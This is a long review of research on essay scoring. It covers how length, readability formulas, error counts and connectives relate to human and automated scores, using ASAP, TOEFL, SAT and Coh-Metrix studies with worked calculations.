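If conjunctions predict scores mainly through length, it matters why longer essays score higher. Kundu and Barbosa think that better students write more, and that length itself "has no real bearing" on the score. They base this view on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation.

Their own rubric, however, describes a Task 1 essay at score 1 as "undeveloped" and one at score 6 as "well-developed", with "fully elaborated reasons with specific details". A pupil can't elaborate several reasons in three sentences, so the rubric requires some of the credit that longer essays receive. Raters may also score a long essay higher than it deserves because its length impresses them. The correlation of 0.74 could reflect both kinds of credit, as well as the effect of ability.

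In 2005, the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, a US college admissions test, and critics complained that the essay rewarded wordiness. In response, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, analysed 2,820 essays for the Board. Word count correlated 0.62 with the score and explained 39% of the variance in scores. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 across six essay questions.

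Kobrin and colleagues defended the scoring by arguing that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view. They cited a 220-word essay that scored 11 out of 12 and a 329-word essay that scored 12. The average essay had 290 words, so a writer could get a top score without writing a very long essay. However, these two examples are compatible with a general tendency to reward length.

Their data also contain a hint that raters favored essays that reached the second page, as some students believed they would. After adjustment for word count, these essays averaged 7.2 and the others 6.5. Large handwriting or wide spacing can push an essay onto a second page without improving its argument. But the adjustment may not remove the whole effect of word count, since essays that stopped on the first page also tended to have fewer words.

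Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argues that the strong link between length and score is a product of short, timed tests. He had taught writing at MIT and was one of the SAT essay's best-known critics. Using College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and his own data, he compared how much of the variance in scores length explained under different time limits:

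| Time allowed | Variance explained by length |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| 1 hour | about 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |

He also cites a study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, in which length explained only 1.7% of the variance in grades.

The decline is steep, but the rows differ in students and assignments as well as time. Longer assignments also often specify a length, and if every student writes close to the required length, it can't predict much. Perelman uses this in his argument, because most writing outside tests has an expected length. A 25-minute essay on an unfamiliar topic usually doesn't, so students may feel they should write as much as they can.

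Perelman's figures fit Kundu and Barbosa's account fairly well. Under severe time pressure, a fluent writer produces more text, and probably better text, but a slow writer can also finish when given three days. If raters simply rewarded length, the correlation between length and score should weaken less when writers have more time, at least where essays still vary in length.

A more direct test of Kundu and Barbosa's claim needs a measure of ability that does not come from the essay. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) measured the English proficiency of upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland by combining each student's English grade, reading and listening test results, and confidence in writing English. The students had 30 minutes to write a TOEFL essay, and trained ETS raters scored 2,389 of these essays.

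More proficient students tended to write longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38% of the variance in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%.

If ability were the only link between length and score, word count should have added almost nothing, and the correlation between length and score would have been about 0.23 (0.36 × 0.65, where 0.65 is the weight of proficiency in the model without length). The weight for length in a model without proficiency was 0.59. This is evidence against the claim that length has no bearing on the score, but the proficiency measure was incomplete because it did not include a separate writing test. Length may therefore have partly reflected writing skills that a reading or listening test does not measure. Students who tried harder may also have written both longer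 and better essays.

Fleckenstein and colleagues then ran an experiment with 84 trainee teachers who had no experience rating such essays. They chose 45 essays, five for each combination of length and expert score. Each trainee rated nine, one from each combination. The table shows the trainees' average ratings on the TOEFL scale from 0 to 5.

| Expert score | Short (up to 261 words) | Medium (262–318 words) | Long (319 words or more) |
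|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees rated shorter essays higher, mainly among the weakest essays. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that many language teachers think of writing in a foreign language as avoiding mistakes, and longer texts usually contain more mistakes.

The researchers acknowledge another possible reading. They treated two essays with the same expert score as equally good. If the experts had given extra credit for length, a long essay with a score of 2 would be worse than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees would be right to rate it lower. The researchers think it implausible that trainees are less biased than trained experts, but the experiment can't rule this out. It does show that not every reader automatically rewards length.

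Two recent papers compare human scores with those of language models, which depend less on essay length. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, and 0.64 after controlling for the median model score. So human raters gave longer essays higher scores even when the models scored the essays about the same. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* attributes a similar pattern to a human tendency to confuse length with quality, but another possible explanation is that the models give too little credit for elaboration. Controlling for model scores also doesn't remove the full effect of quality, because those scores measure it imperfectly.

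Kobrin and colleagues proposed a cleaner experiment, in which raters would score essays that had the same topic and examples and differed only in length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a related comparison in which language models both wrote and graded the answers. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with typical rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But three of the six sets of answers averaged about 230 characters per answer and the other three about 520, and the two groups had almost the same average score, 0.875 and 0.868. According to the paper, within a question, an answer that meets more of the rubric's criteria is usually longer, so length predicts the score even though the grader does not reward it. Human raters might behave differently, especially when they give a single score for overall quality instead of checking an answer against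 a list of criteria.

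## Readability indices and error counts in the same school essays

Longer essays tend to contain more conjunctions and give pupils more chances to make mistakes. A readability index combines averages, such as words per sentence, so a pupil can't raise it just by writing more in the same style. Kundu and Barbosa correlated eight readability indices and six error counts with the human scores for their two sets of ASAP essays. Most of the correlations were weak, and the error counts correlated positively with the scores, although one would expect essays with more errors to score lower.

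### How the formulas work

Most readability indices combine a measure of sentence length with a measure of word difficulty. The table gives five common formulas, and its last two columns apply them to two versions of an invented 200-word essay, one divided into 14 sentences and the other with only two full stops. Both versions average 1.3 syllables and 4.2 letters per word and contain ten words of three or more syllables.

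| Index | Formula | 14 sentences | 2 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59 | 5.3 | 38.8 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word | 82.4 | −4.6 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables) | 7.7 | 42.0 |
| Automated Readability Index | 4.71 × characters per word + 0.5 × words per sentence − 21.43 | 5.5 | 48.4 |
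| Coleman–Liau | 0.0588 × letters per 100 words − 0.296 × sentences per 100 words − 15.8 | 6.8 | 8.6 |

Four of the five indices give a US school grade, so a higher number means a harder text, but a higher Flesch Reading Ease score means an easier one.

With 14 sentences, the essay averages 14.3 words per sentence, and its Flesch–Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 14.3 + 11.8 × 1.3 − 15.59, or about 5. If the same words are punctuated as only two sentences, the average rises to 100 words per sentence and the grade to about 39, which is above any school grade.

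The Coleman–Liau index rises by less than two grades, because it uses sentences per 100 words instead of words per sentence. The first version of the essay has seven sentences per 100 words, so even removing every full stop would add only 7 × 0.296, or about two grades. A missing full stop can have a much larger effect in the other four formulas, because sentence length has no upper limit.

### Correlations between readability and human scores

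Kundu and Barbosa used three other indices. SMOG is based on the square root of the number of words with three or more syllables per 30 sentences. Dale–Chall combines sentence length with the share of words not on a list of familiar words. Linsear Write gives extra points for words of three or more syllables and divides the total by the number of sentences.

| Index | Task 1, rater 1 | Task 1, rater 2 | Task 7, rater 1 | Task 7, rater 2 |
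|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman–Liau | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| SMOG | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Linsear Write | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gunning Fog | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

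No index explains more than 10% of the variance in scores. For the letters about computers (Task 1), Coleman–Liau explains the most, about 9%, and the Flesch–Kincaid grade explains almost nothing. For the narratives about patience (Task 7), Gunning Fog explains the most, but essays with a higher Fog grade tended to get lower scores.

Some of the indices rise for easier text and others for harder text, so the same sign can mean opposite things. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which compares readability metrics with human judgments, treats Linsear Write as one of the indices that rise for easier text. But in Kundu and Barbosa's results it behaves much like Gunning Fog, so they probably used the version that gives a school grade.

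Kundu and Barbosa conclude that readability had little influence on the raters, but that essays that were harder to read tended to get higher marks. The second conclusion fits the Task 1 letters better than the Task 7 narratives. With rater 1's scores, harder text goes with higher scores on six of the eight indices for Task 1, although two of those correlations are only 0.01 and 0.02. For Task 7, easier text goes with higher scores on six of the eight. Kundu and Barbosa interpret the negative correlations as a sign that less readable texts get high grades, but a negative correlation has that meaning only for Flesch Reading Ease.

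### Do long words and long sentences cancel out?

The correlations may be weak because readability formulas add word length to sentence length, and the two may correlate with scores in opposite directions. Pupils who use longer words tend to get higher scores. In Page's sample, average word length correlated 0.51 with the teachers' ratings. Sentence length is a less clear sign of skill, because a skilled pupil may write a long sentence with several well-connected clauses, while a weaker one may produce an equally long sentence by leaving out full stops. If run-on sentences are common enough, longer sentences will go with lower scores on average.

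For example, the weak letter that Kundu and Barbosa reprint, with nine conjunctions in 90 words, has only three sentences and about 122 syllables, so its Flesch–Kincaid grade is about 12, the last year of high school. Its middle sentence is 46 words long, partly because the pupil left out a full stop after "family". Adding the full stop lowers the grade to about 9.

The two Flesch formulas allow a partial test of this explanation because they use the same two measurements with different weights. An extra 0.1 syllables per word has the same effect as three extra words per sentence in the Flesch–Kincaid formula and about eight in Flesch Reading Ease, so word length counts for much more in Flesch Reading Ease. If long words go with high scores and long sentences with low ones, Flesch Reading Ease should show a stronger link between harder text and higher scores. It does on Task 1, with a correlation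 of −0.17 compared with 0.02 for Flesch–Kincaid. On Task 7, harder text goes with lower scores under both formulas, but the link is weaker for Flesch Reading Ease, which also fits the explanation.

A calculation shows how the cancellation could work. If sentence length and word length are unrelated across the essays, then

correlation of the index with the score = (p × s + q × w) / √(p² + q²)

Here *s* and *w* are the correlations of sentence length and word length with the score, and *p* and *q* are the standard deviations of the two parts of the formula. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 words for average sentence length and 0.08 syllables for average word length. For Flesch–Kincaid, *p* is then 0.39 × 6 = 2.34 and *q* is 11.8 × 0.08 = 0.94. If *s* is −0.11 and *w* is 0.33, the index correlates at 0.02 with the score. The same assumptions give −0.17 for Flesch Reading Ease. Both results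 match rater 1's figures for Task 1. Because the inputs are assumed, the match shows only that cancellation could produce the published correlations.

The other indices mostly fit the same pattern. Coleman–Liau is least affected by missing full stops and has the highest correlation on Task 1. SMOG takes a square root, which reduces the effect of very long sentences, and its correlation is positive on both tasks. The indices that depend more on sentence length have correlations near or below zero.

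Gunning Fog fits less well. It gives sentence length about the same weight as Flesch–Kincaid does, but its correlation is about 0.2 lower on Task 1 and 0.1 lower on Task 7. "Computer" has three syllables, so Fog counts it as a difficult word every time a pupil uses it, and weaker writers may repeat it more. But SMOG also counts words of three or more syllables, and its correlation on Task 1 is positive, so repetition explains at most part of the difference.

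Genre may explain the difference between the two tasks. A story can work well with short sentences and dialogue, while a persuasive letter often needs longer sentences to give reasons. The length figures offer some support for this. On Task 1, the letter, word count predicts rater 1's scores better than sentence count does (0.74 compared with 0.63), but on Task 7, the story, the two are about equal (0.62 and 0.61). High-scoring letters may therefore have had somewhat longer sentences than other letters, while high-scoring stories probably didn't gain from longer sentences.

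Edited texts would be a useful comparison because their full stops are usually in the right places. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) applied readability formulas to 6,171 texts in work on tutoring software for learners of English. Gunning Fog correlated strongly and positively with Coleman–Liau and the Automated Readability Index, so the formulas largely repeated the same information. In the school letters, Fog and Coleman–Liau correlate with scores in opposite directions. In the 2020 study, the formulas also generally had smaller effects than their components, especially sentence length. If most of that study's texts were professionally edited, sentence length may have been a good sign of their difficulty but a poor sign of quality in pupils' essays.

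A simpler explanation for the weak correlations is that the formulas measure readability poorly. In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) found that readability measures generally did not correlate well with human judgments of simplified texts. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), rank correlations with human judgments across five datasets ranged from −0.33 to 0.56 for the Automated Readability Index and from −0.37 to 0.52 for Dale–Chall. Poor measurement can explain why no index does well, but it doesn't predict the difference between the two Flesch formulas.

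Correlating the scores with sentence length and word length separately would give better evidence. Researchers could also insert the missing full stops in a sample of essays and recalculate the indices. If run-on sentences cause the cancellation, the Flesch–Kincaid correlation should rise clearly, while the Coleman–Liau correlation should hardly change.

A higher readability index does not necessarily mean better writing. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) examined compositions that students of English as a foreign language wrote with help from language models. Readability scores, where higher meant more complex, tended to rise with the share of AI-generated text, while teachers' scores tended to rise with the share the students had written themselves. The paper attributes the low readability scores of student writing to the simpler, shorter words that less proficient writers use.

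### Error counts rise slightly with the score

Kundu and Barbosa counted errors with two free programs. Aspell checks spelling, and LanguageTool also checks grammar, style, punctuation and capitalisation. Judging by the paper's averages, Aspell found about nine misspellings per letter and four per narrative. The table gives the correlations with the human scores. The last column uses the ASAP++ conventions scores for the Task 1 letters, each scored by one annotator.

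| Error count | Task 1, rater 1 | Task 1, rater 2 | Task 7, rater 1 | Task 7, rater 2 | Task 1, conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (Aspell) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Spelling (LanguageTool) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| Grammar (LanguageTool) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Style (LanguageTool) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Punctuation (LanguageTool) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
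| Capitalisation (LanguageTool) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Essays with more errors got slightly higher overall scores, for every kind of error and from both raters. The correlations are small, with the largest explaining about 4% of the variance, but it is odd that none is negative. In Page's 1967 sample, spelling errors correlated at −0.21 with the teachers' ratings.

The error counts have correlations close to zero even with the conventions scores, where a penalty for errors seems more likely. LanguageTool's count of spelling errors explains less than 1% of the variance in the conventions score, which is supposed to cover spelling.

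Kundu and Barbosa infer that human raters may have trouble identifying errors consistently and adjusting their grades for them, and suggest that raters may value coherent, interesting writing more than technical accuracy. One letter they reprint misspells "computers" in four ways, including "coumputors" and "coumpurts", and still got 4 out of 6, slightly below the average of about 4.3.

According to the paper, a penalty for errors would follow the rubric. This is clearer for Task 7, whose rubric includes conventions, than for Task 1, whose printed rubric does not mention spelling, grammar or punctuation. The Task 1 rubric describes the weakest essays as awkward, fragmented and possibly hard to understand, so errors could lower a score if they make an essay harder to follow. A rater could still excuse a misspelling in a clear, well-supported letter without breaking the rubric.

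### Error count and error rate

Error counts also depend on how much a pupil wrote. Suppose one essay has 8 errors in 200 words and another has 10 errors in 500 words. The second has more errors, but its error rate is 2%, compared with 4% for the first. Longer essays usually get higher scores, so a higher error count can appear to go with better writing even when the higher-scoring essays have lower error rates.

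The weak 90-word letter contains ten strings that are not English words, such as "probly" and "truk". That is close to the average of nine misspellings per letter, so a raw count would make it look ordinary, even though its error rate is about one word in nine.

Kundu and Barbosa correlated the scores with the number of errors, without dividing by length. As with conjunctions, they don't report the correlation between this number and word count, which is needed to calculate a partial correlation. For Aspell's count on Task 1, the partial correlation with rater 1's scores is zero if the unreported correlation is 0.14 / 0.74, or 0.19. If it is higher, letters with more misspellings tended to get lower scores than other letters of the same length.

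If misspellings correlated 0.4 with word count, their partial correlation with rater 1's scores, controlling for word count, would be −0.25. With the conventions scores, which correlate 0.63 with word count, it would be −0.42. A substantial relationship could therefore exist despite a raw correlation of −0.05. The missing correlation between misspellings and word count may be well below 0.4, though, because the pupils who write most are often the better spellers.

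ChatGPT's scores, which hardly depended on length, correlated at −0.12 and −0.24 with the Aspell error counts on the two tasks. This fits the length explanation, but the correlations would also be negative if the model penalised errors more than the raters did.

Studies that use error rates give mixed results. For *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English* (Flor, Futagi and colleagues, 2015), annotators marked the misspellings in 3,000 GRE and TOEFL essays. The average error rate was 2.74%, and it fell as essay scores rose, for both native and non-native speakers. The scoring guides for these tests do not require raters to penalise spelling errors, so the rate may have fallen because people who write better essays usually also spell better. Raters may also have penalised errors without being told to.

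Data from TOEFL and GRE essays suggest a second reason why strong writers may still make many errors, which is that longer words are harder to spell. In TOEFL essays with a middle score of 3, writers misspelled 4.3% of their six-letter words and 19% of their eleven-letter words. A pupil who writes "consequently" instead of "so" therefore runs a greater risk of a spelling error. The effect is probably small, because average word length in GRE essays differed by only about 0.3 letters between the lowest and highest scores.

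Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017), in *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, used a companion ASAP collection of short answers, mainly about science and reading passages. Teachers were meant to score these answers for content only. The researchers found no significant correlation between the score and the number of misspellings divided by answer length, as one would expect if the teachers ignored spelling.

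A single slip can change the error rate of a short text a lot. Juffs and Naismith (2025), in *Identifying and analyzing noisy spelling errors in a second language corpus*, calculated errors per 100 words for 5,774 texts by learners of English and left out texts of fewer than 66 words. For their statistical model, they rounded the rates to whole numbers, which turned nearly 79% of them into zeros. The learners' scores on a writing sample from the start of their course barely correlated with their errors (no stronger than −0.07), though the rounding may have hidden some of the relationship.

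### What automatic checkers miss

Kundu and Barbosa considered whether faulty error detection could explain the positive correlations. They checked the words that Aspell flagged in about ten essays and compared its counts with LanguageTool's. The two spelling counts correlated at 0.95 for the letters and 0.75 for the narratives, which they took as evidence that the counts are accurate.

Agreement between two checkers is limited evidence that either is accurate. Spelling checkers that look words up in a list tend to miss the same errors, misspellings that happen to be other words. The 90-word letter has "there" for "their" three times and "sell" for "sale", and a checker that only looks up words would accept all four. Both counts also tend to rise with essay length, so they can correlate highly even if both programs miss many errors.

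Roughly one misspelling in six falls in this blind spot because it is a real word, such as "effected" for "affected". Horbach and colleagues annotated 297 spelling errors by hand and found 48 (16%) of this kind. In the corpus that Flor and colleagues studied, the share was 17.6%, which is probably too low because the annotators had not yet searched exhaustively for such errors.

Spell checkers also flag correct words. Horbach and colleagues tested several dictionaries on the short answers. With the smallest, only 25% of the flagged words were real misspellings, although it caught 98% of the errors. With HunSpell, a larger dictionary, 63% of the flagged words were real misspellings. Adding about 600 words from the reading material and scoring rubrics raised this to 88%. They didn't test Aspell, so its accuracy on the essays may have been better or worse.

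False alarms could make the correlation between error counts and scores more positive, because longer essays and essays with richer vocabularies contain more words that a dictionary might lack. Some of LanguageTool's categories also flag normal British English. Kundu and Barbosa's examples of errors include the spelling "colour" and the phrase "Open your books at page 6".

An error count also rises each time a pupil repeats a misspelling, even though the repeats reflect a single gap in knowledge. A pupil who can't spell "computer" adds an error with every mention in an essay about computers. Among the short answers to one question about stretching plastics, "streched" appeared 117 times. A program could count each misspelled word only once, but none of the six counts in the table does this.

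### Experiments on how errors affect raters

An experiment can separate the effect of errors from that of length by changing only the errors. In 1966 and 1967, Scannell and Marshall asked readers to grade only the content of versions of a history essay that differed in spelling, punctuation and grammar alone. Versions with more than three spelling errors per 100 words got lower content grades than those with fewer errors.

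In 1993, Sweedler-Brown took six essays by second-language students and prepared versions of each that differed only in their errors. Professional raters gave the versions with more errors lower ratings for content and organisation as well as for language.

In a more recent experiment, 51 trainee English teachers in Germany and Switzerland each rated four argumentative essays by secondary-school learners of English, two strong and two weak. All the essays were between 450 and 465 words long, so error count was nearly proportional to error rate. The researchers made two versions of each essay, with one or seven spelling and punctuation errors per 100 words, and each trainee read two essays at each error rate.

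The trainees gave essays with many errors lower scores overall and for spelling. They also scored them lower for vocabulary, grammar, supporting arguments, paragraph organisation and task completion, although the two versions were the same in these respects. This is a halo effect, in which one quality of a text influences judgments of another. Only the rating of the introduction and conclusion was unaffected.

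These results make it unlikely that the positive correlations in ASAP are due to readers generally failing to notice errors. Essay length is a better explanation, although nobody can confirm it without the missing correlation between errors and length. The ASAP raters may still have given errors less weight than the trainees did. They scored pupils who were mostly writing in their first language, and the Task 1 rubric didn't include spelling. The trainees had to score spelling separately, which probably drew their attention to it. The contrast between one and seven errors per 100 words was also large.

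A model trained on scores that contain a halo effect can learn it too. In a second experiment, with 66 trainees, the researchers tried to reduce the effect with a one-sentence warning. Thirty trainees read that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' assessments of text quality, and the other 36 read a general request to be balanced and fair. The warning reduced the effect of errors on the scores for supporting arguments, vocabulary and task completion. It made no significant difference to the scores for grammar, paragraph organisation, or the introduction and conclusion.

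## Connectives among many text measures: the Coh-Metrix studies and later models

Kundu and Barbosa correlated each feature with the scores separately, and mostly used raw totals per essay. Other researchers have measured connectives alongside dozens of other text properties. They usually count connectives per sentence or per 1,000 words, and have mostly found little or no relationship between connectives and scores. Much of this research uses Coh-Metrix, a text-analysis program that Arthur Graesser, Danielle McNamara and colleagues described in 2004.

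### Cohesion and coherence

Coh-Metrix combines dictionaries, a grammatical parser and statistical measures of word meaning to compute more than a hundred indices of a text. Some describe properties of the words, such as how common or concrete they are, and some describe the grammar of the sentences. Others measure cohesion, the visible links between parts of the text. Two neighbouring sentences can be linked by a repeated noun or by a connective that states a relation, such as cause ("because") or contrast ("although").

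Coherence depends on the reader as well as the text. A text is coherent to readers who can fit its statements together into one picture. *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality* (McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy, 2010) illustrates the difference between cohesion and coherence with a passage about American football. In the first sentence a player throws the ball to a teammate, and in the last the teammate leaps to catch it. The two sentences between them explain that many sports use balls and that a football is not a sphere. The passage is cohesive because every sentence mentions a ball, but it would be more coherent without the middle two sentences.

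A text can also be coherent with few explicit links. "The road was icy. The car crashed" has no connective, but most readers infer the cause. Reading experiments have found that explicit links help people who know little about a topic. People who know more can do without them, and sometimes learn more from a text with gaps because they have to work out the connections themselves. Essay raters are skilled readers who have often read many answers to the same question, so they may not need the links.

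### Twenty-six cohesion indices in 120 college essays

McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy collected 120 argumentative essays by first-year students at Mississippi State University. The students were all native English speakers and wrote outside class without a time limit. Five writing tutors scored the essays from 1 to 6 using the SAT essay rubric. The researchers then divided them into 67 low-scoring essays (3 or below) and 53 high-scoring ones.

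They tested 53 Coh-Metrix indices, including 13 of connectives and 13 of repetition across sentences. None of these 26 cohesion indices differed significantly between the low-rated and high-rated essays or correlated significantly with the scores. Three other indices separated the groups best.

| Measure | Low-rated essays | High-rated essays | Correlation with score | Variance explained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
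| Words before the main verb | 4.06 | 4.89 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Lexical diversity | 72.6 | 78.7 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Word frequency (logarithm) | 3.17 | 3.13 | −0.35 | 12% |

"The dog ate" has two words before its main verb, and a sentence that opens with a long clause may have dozens. The lexical diversity index is roughly the number of words a writer uses before repetition lowers the share of different words below a fixed threshold. Higher-rated essays therefore had more complex sentences, more varied vocabulary and rarer words, all of which tend to make a text harder to read.

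Together, the three measures explained 22% of the variance in scores. They correctly classified 28 of 40 held-out essays, compared with 22 if every essay had been labeled low-rated.

This was a fairer test of connectives than the ASAP correlations, because length varied much less. The essays had to be between 500 and 1,000 words, and high-rated essays averaged only 49 words more than low-rated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

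The sample was small, though. The researchers compared the groups on 80 essays and held back the other 40. With 80 essays, a true correlation of 0.18, the figure Page found for connectives, would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. The study is good evidence against a strong relationship between connectives and scores, but it could have missed a weak one.

The paper also reprints a high-rated and a low-rated essay on whether television has replaced religion as the opium of the masses. The two essays use repetition and connectives about equally. According to the researchers, the high-rated essay is plainly more coherent because it has a clear thesis, stays on topic and connects its main arguments. The 26 indices don't measure any of those qualities.

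### Later studies of cohesion

Later studies by the same group often found that better or older writers used fewer visible links. Tate, Kim and Collins (2024), in *Linguistic Features of Secondary School Writing*, describe a 2011 comparison of essays from 9th grade, 11th grade and the first year of college. The older students used more sophisticated words and more complex sentences, but fewer cohesive features.

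*Linguistic microfeatures to predict L2 writing proficiency* (Crossley, Kyle and colleagues, 2014) summarises two studies, from 2012 and 2013, of essays by learners of English. Higher-rated essays contained fewer conditional connectives (e.g. "if ... then"), fewer connectives such as "and", "also" and "then", and less repetition of content words. However, the paper cites research from 2001 in which more advanced learners used more connectives.

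Essays that people judge more cohesive and coherent do tend to score higher. In Li and Ng's collection of 1,006 learner essays, overall quality correlated 0.63 with annotators' ratings of coherence and 0.53 with their ratings of cohesion. A general impression of each essay probably raised both correlations, as with Page's trait ratings. But unlike a program that counts connectives, annotators can also judge whether a connective fits.

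One of their sample essays, about prisons, shows how far apart the ratings can be. It received 3.5 out of 4 for cohesion, with a small deduction for starting too many sentences with "and" and "but". Its argument received only 2 for persuasiveness, and its overall score was 2.5.

### Essays by learners of English

Crossley and colleagues tried to predict the scores of 480 TOEFL essays, which answered two different questions. They began with 189 text measures and removed those that differed between the questions, did not correlate with scores or largely duplicated another measure. A stepwise regression, which adds one feature at a time for as long as the prediction improves, then selected six:

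- the number of different words
- how easily the words call up a mental image (fewer such words went with higher scores)
- the share of key words that other test-takers used for the same question
- the use of "and"
- the similarity in meaning between the body and the conclusion
- the use of perfect verb forms, such as "has written"

The six features explained 51% of the variance in scores for the 320 essays used to fit the model, and 60% for the other 160. The number of different words alone explained 43% in the first group, but it correlated 0.84 with word count, so much of its predictive power probably came from essay length.

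The use of "and" correlated 0.39 with the scores, which corresponds to 15% of the variance, but it added only 1 percentage point to the variance the model explained. Essay length may explain the drop, because the feature looks like a raw count, even though the paper calls it an "incidence". In two groups of 15 and 5 essays it averaged 3.6 and 5.4, which give totals of exactly 54 and 27, and the published standard deviations also fit whole-number counts.

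Other connectives had weaker correlations, both positive and negative. The correlation was 0.25 for linking adverbs such as "however", 0.20 for subordinating conjunctions, and −0.12 for one category of causal connectives.

In the few essays the model misjudged most, the number of different words worked as a shortcut. The model scored five essays at least two points too high and 15 at least two points too low. The overrated essays averaged 167 different words and the underrated ones 132, but two new raters gave the overrated essays much lower marks for spelling (2.2 compared with 4.9) and coherence (3.0 compared with 4.1). The software did not measure errors, and a program that treats each new misspelling as a new word would count it as evidence of a larger vocabulary.

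Vajjala (2016), in *Automated assessment of non-native learner essays*, compared two collections. One contained 3,207 TOEFL essays, divided equally among low, medium and high scores. The other contained 1,238 texts, scored from 1 to 40, from the First Certificate in English (FCE), a Cambridge examination in which candidates write letters, reports and stories as well as essays.

Vajjala fitted a separate model to each group of features. The connective features came from a program that uses grammar to tell whether a word is working as a connective, which is a more careful method than a word count. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the human scores.

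| Feature group | TOEFL essays | FCE texts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Parts of speech | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Sentence structure | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Spelling and other errors | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Word overlap between sentences | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Reference chains (e.g. "my sister ... she ... her") | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Connectives | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| All features | 0.80 | 0.64 |

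Connectives explained less than 3% of the variance in the TOEFL scores and almost none in the FCE scores. The FCE figures come from only 97 test essays, so they do not rule out a true correlation of 0.2.

The other groups differed considerably between the two collections. Length was a strong predictor for TOEFL but a modest one for FCE, where errors and reference chains were better predictors. Vajjala concluded that there may be no set of features that predicts proficiency in every collection. The two examinations differ in their genres, score scales and marking criteria, and any of these could explain the different results.

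When the TOEFL model also included the writer's native language, the correlation for connectives rose from 0.16 to 0.40. Vajjala suggests that learners with different native languages use connectives differently. A simpler explanation is that native language predicts scores by itself, since the correlations for three other weak groups of measures also rose to 0.40.

### What a group of features adds to a model

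Text features overlap, as Page's did, so a group of them can explain much of the variance alone and still add little to a model that includes the others. Researchers measure what a group adds with an ablation, in which they remove it, refit the model and compare the results.

The 120 college essays provide a small example. For two features that correlate *a* and *c* with the score and *b* with each other,

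variance explained together = (a² + c² − 2abc) / (1 − b²)

Word frequency correlated at −0.35 with the scores and lexical diversity correlated at 0.20. The two measures correlated at −0.51 with each other. Lexical diversity explains 4% of the variance in scores by itself, but adding it to a model based on word frequency alone raises the explained variance only from 12.25% to 12.3%.

Vajjala's results show the same kind of overlap on a larger scale. Length alone explained 42% of the variance in the TOEFL scores and the parts-of-speech features 52%, but all 114 text features together explained only 64%. A model with ten of the features, none of which measured connectives, had a correlation of 0.76 with the scores, compared with 0.80 for the full set.

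Kumar, Fraser and Boulanger (2017), in *Discovering the Predictive Power of Five Baseline Writing Competences*, deliberately built a small model. They used 723 narratives by 10th-graders from ASAP's Task 8, scored from 10 to 60. The model's five variables were spelling accuracy, grammatical accuracy, lexical diversity, similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences, and an index of connectives. It explained 57% of the variance, and its kappa of 0.73 was close to those of much larger systems, but only 49% of its predictions were within two points of the human score.

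The connective index starts from a list of 341 linking words and phrases. For each one, the program multiplies the number of times it occurs by

log(sentences in the essay / (1 + sentences containing the connective))

It then adds up the results and divides by the number of sentences. Suppose a pupil writes ten sentences and puts "however" in four of them. With natural logarithms, the index is 4 × log(10/5) / 10, or 0.28. If the pupil instead uses four different connectives once each, the index is 4 × log(10/2) / 10, or 0.64. The index therefore rises with variety, which was also the better predictor in Kundu and Barbosa's narratives. But a pupil could still raise it by inserting connectives at random.

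Kumar and colleagues also report results for SAGE, a larger system that Zupanc and Bosnić tested on the same narratives. Its kappa was 0.785 with 72 measures of language and content. Adding 29 measures of coherence, such as how the meaning changes from one part of the essay to the next, raised it to 0.805, and adding three that checked statements against a database of common knowledge raised it to 0.81. Removing all 32 added measures would therefore lower kappa by about 0.025, even though coherence and factual consistency are important parts of good writing.

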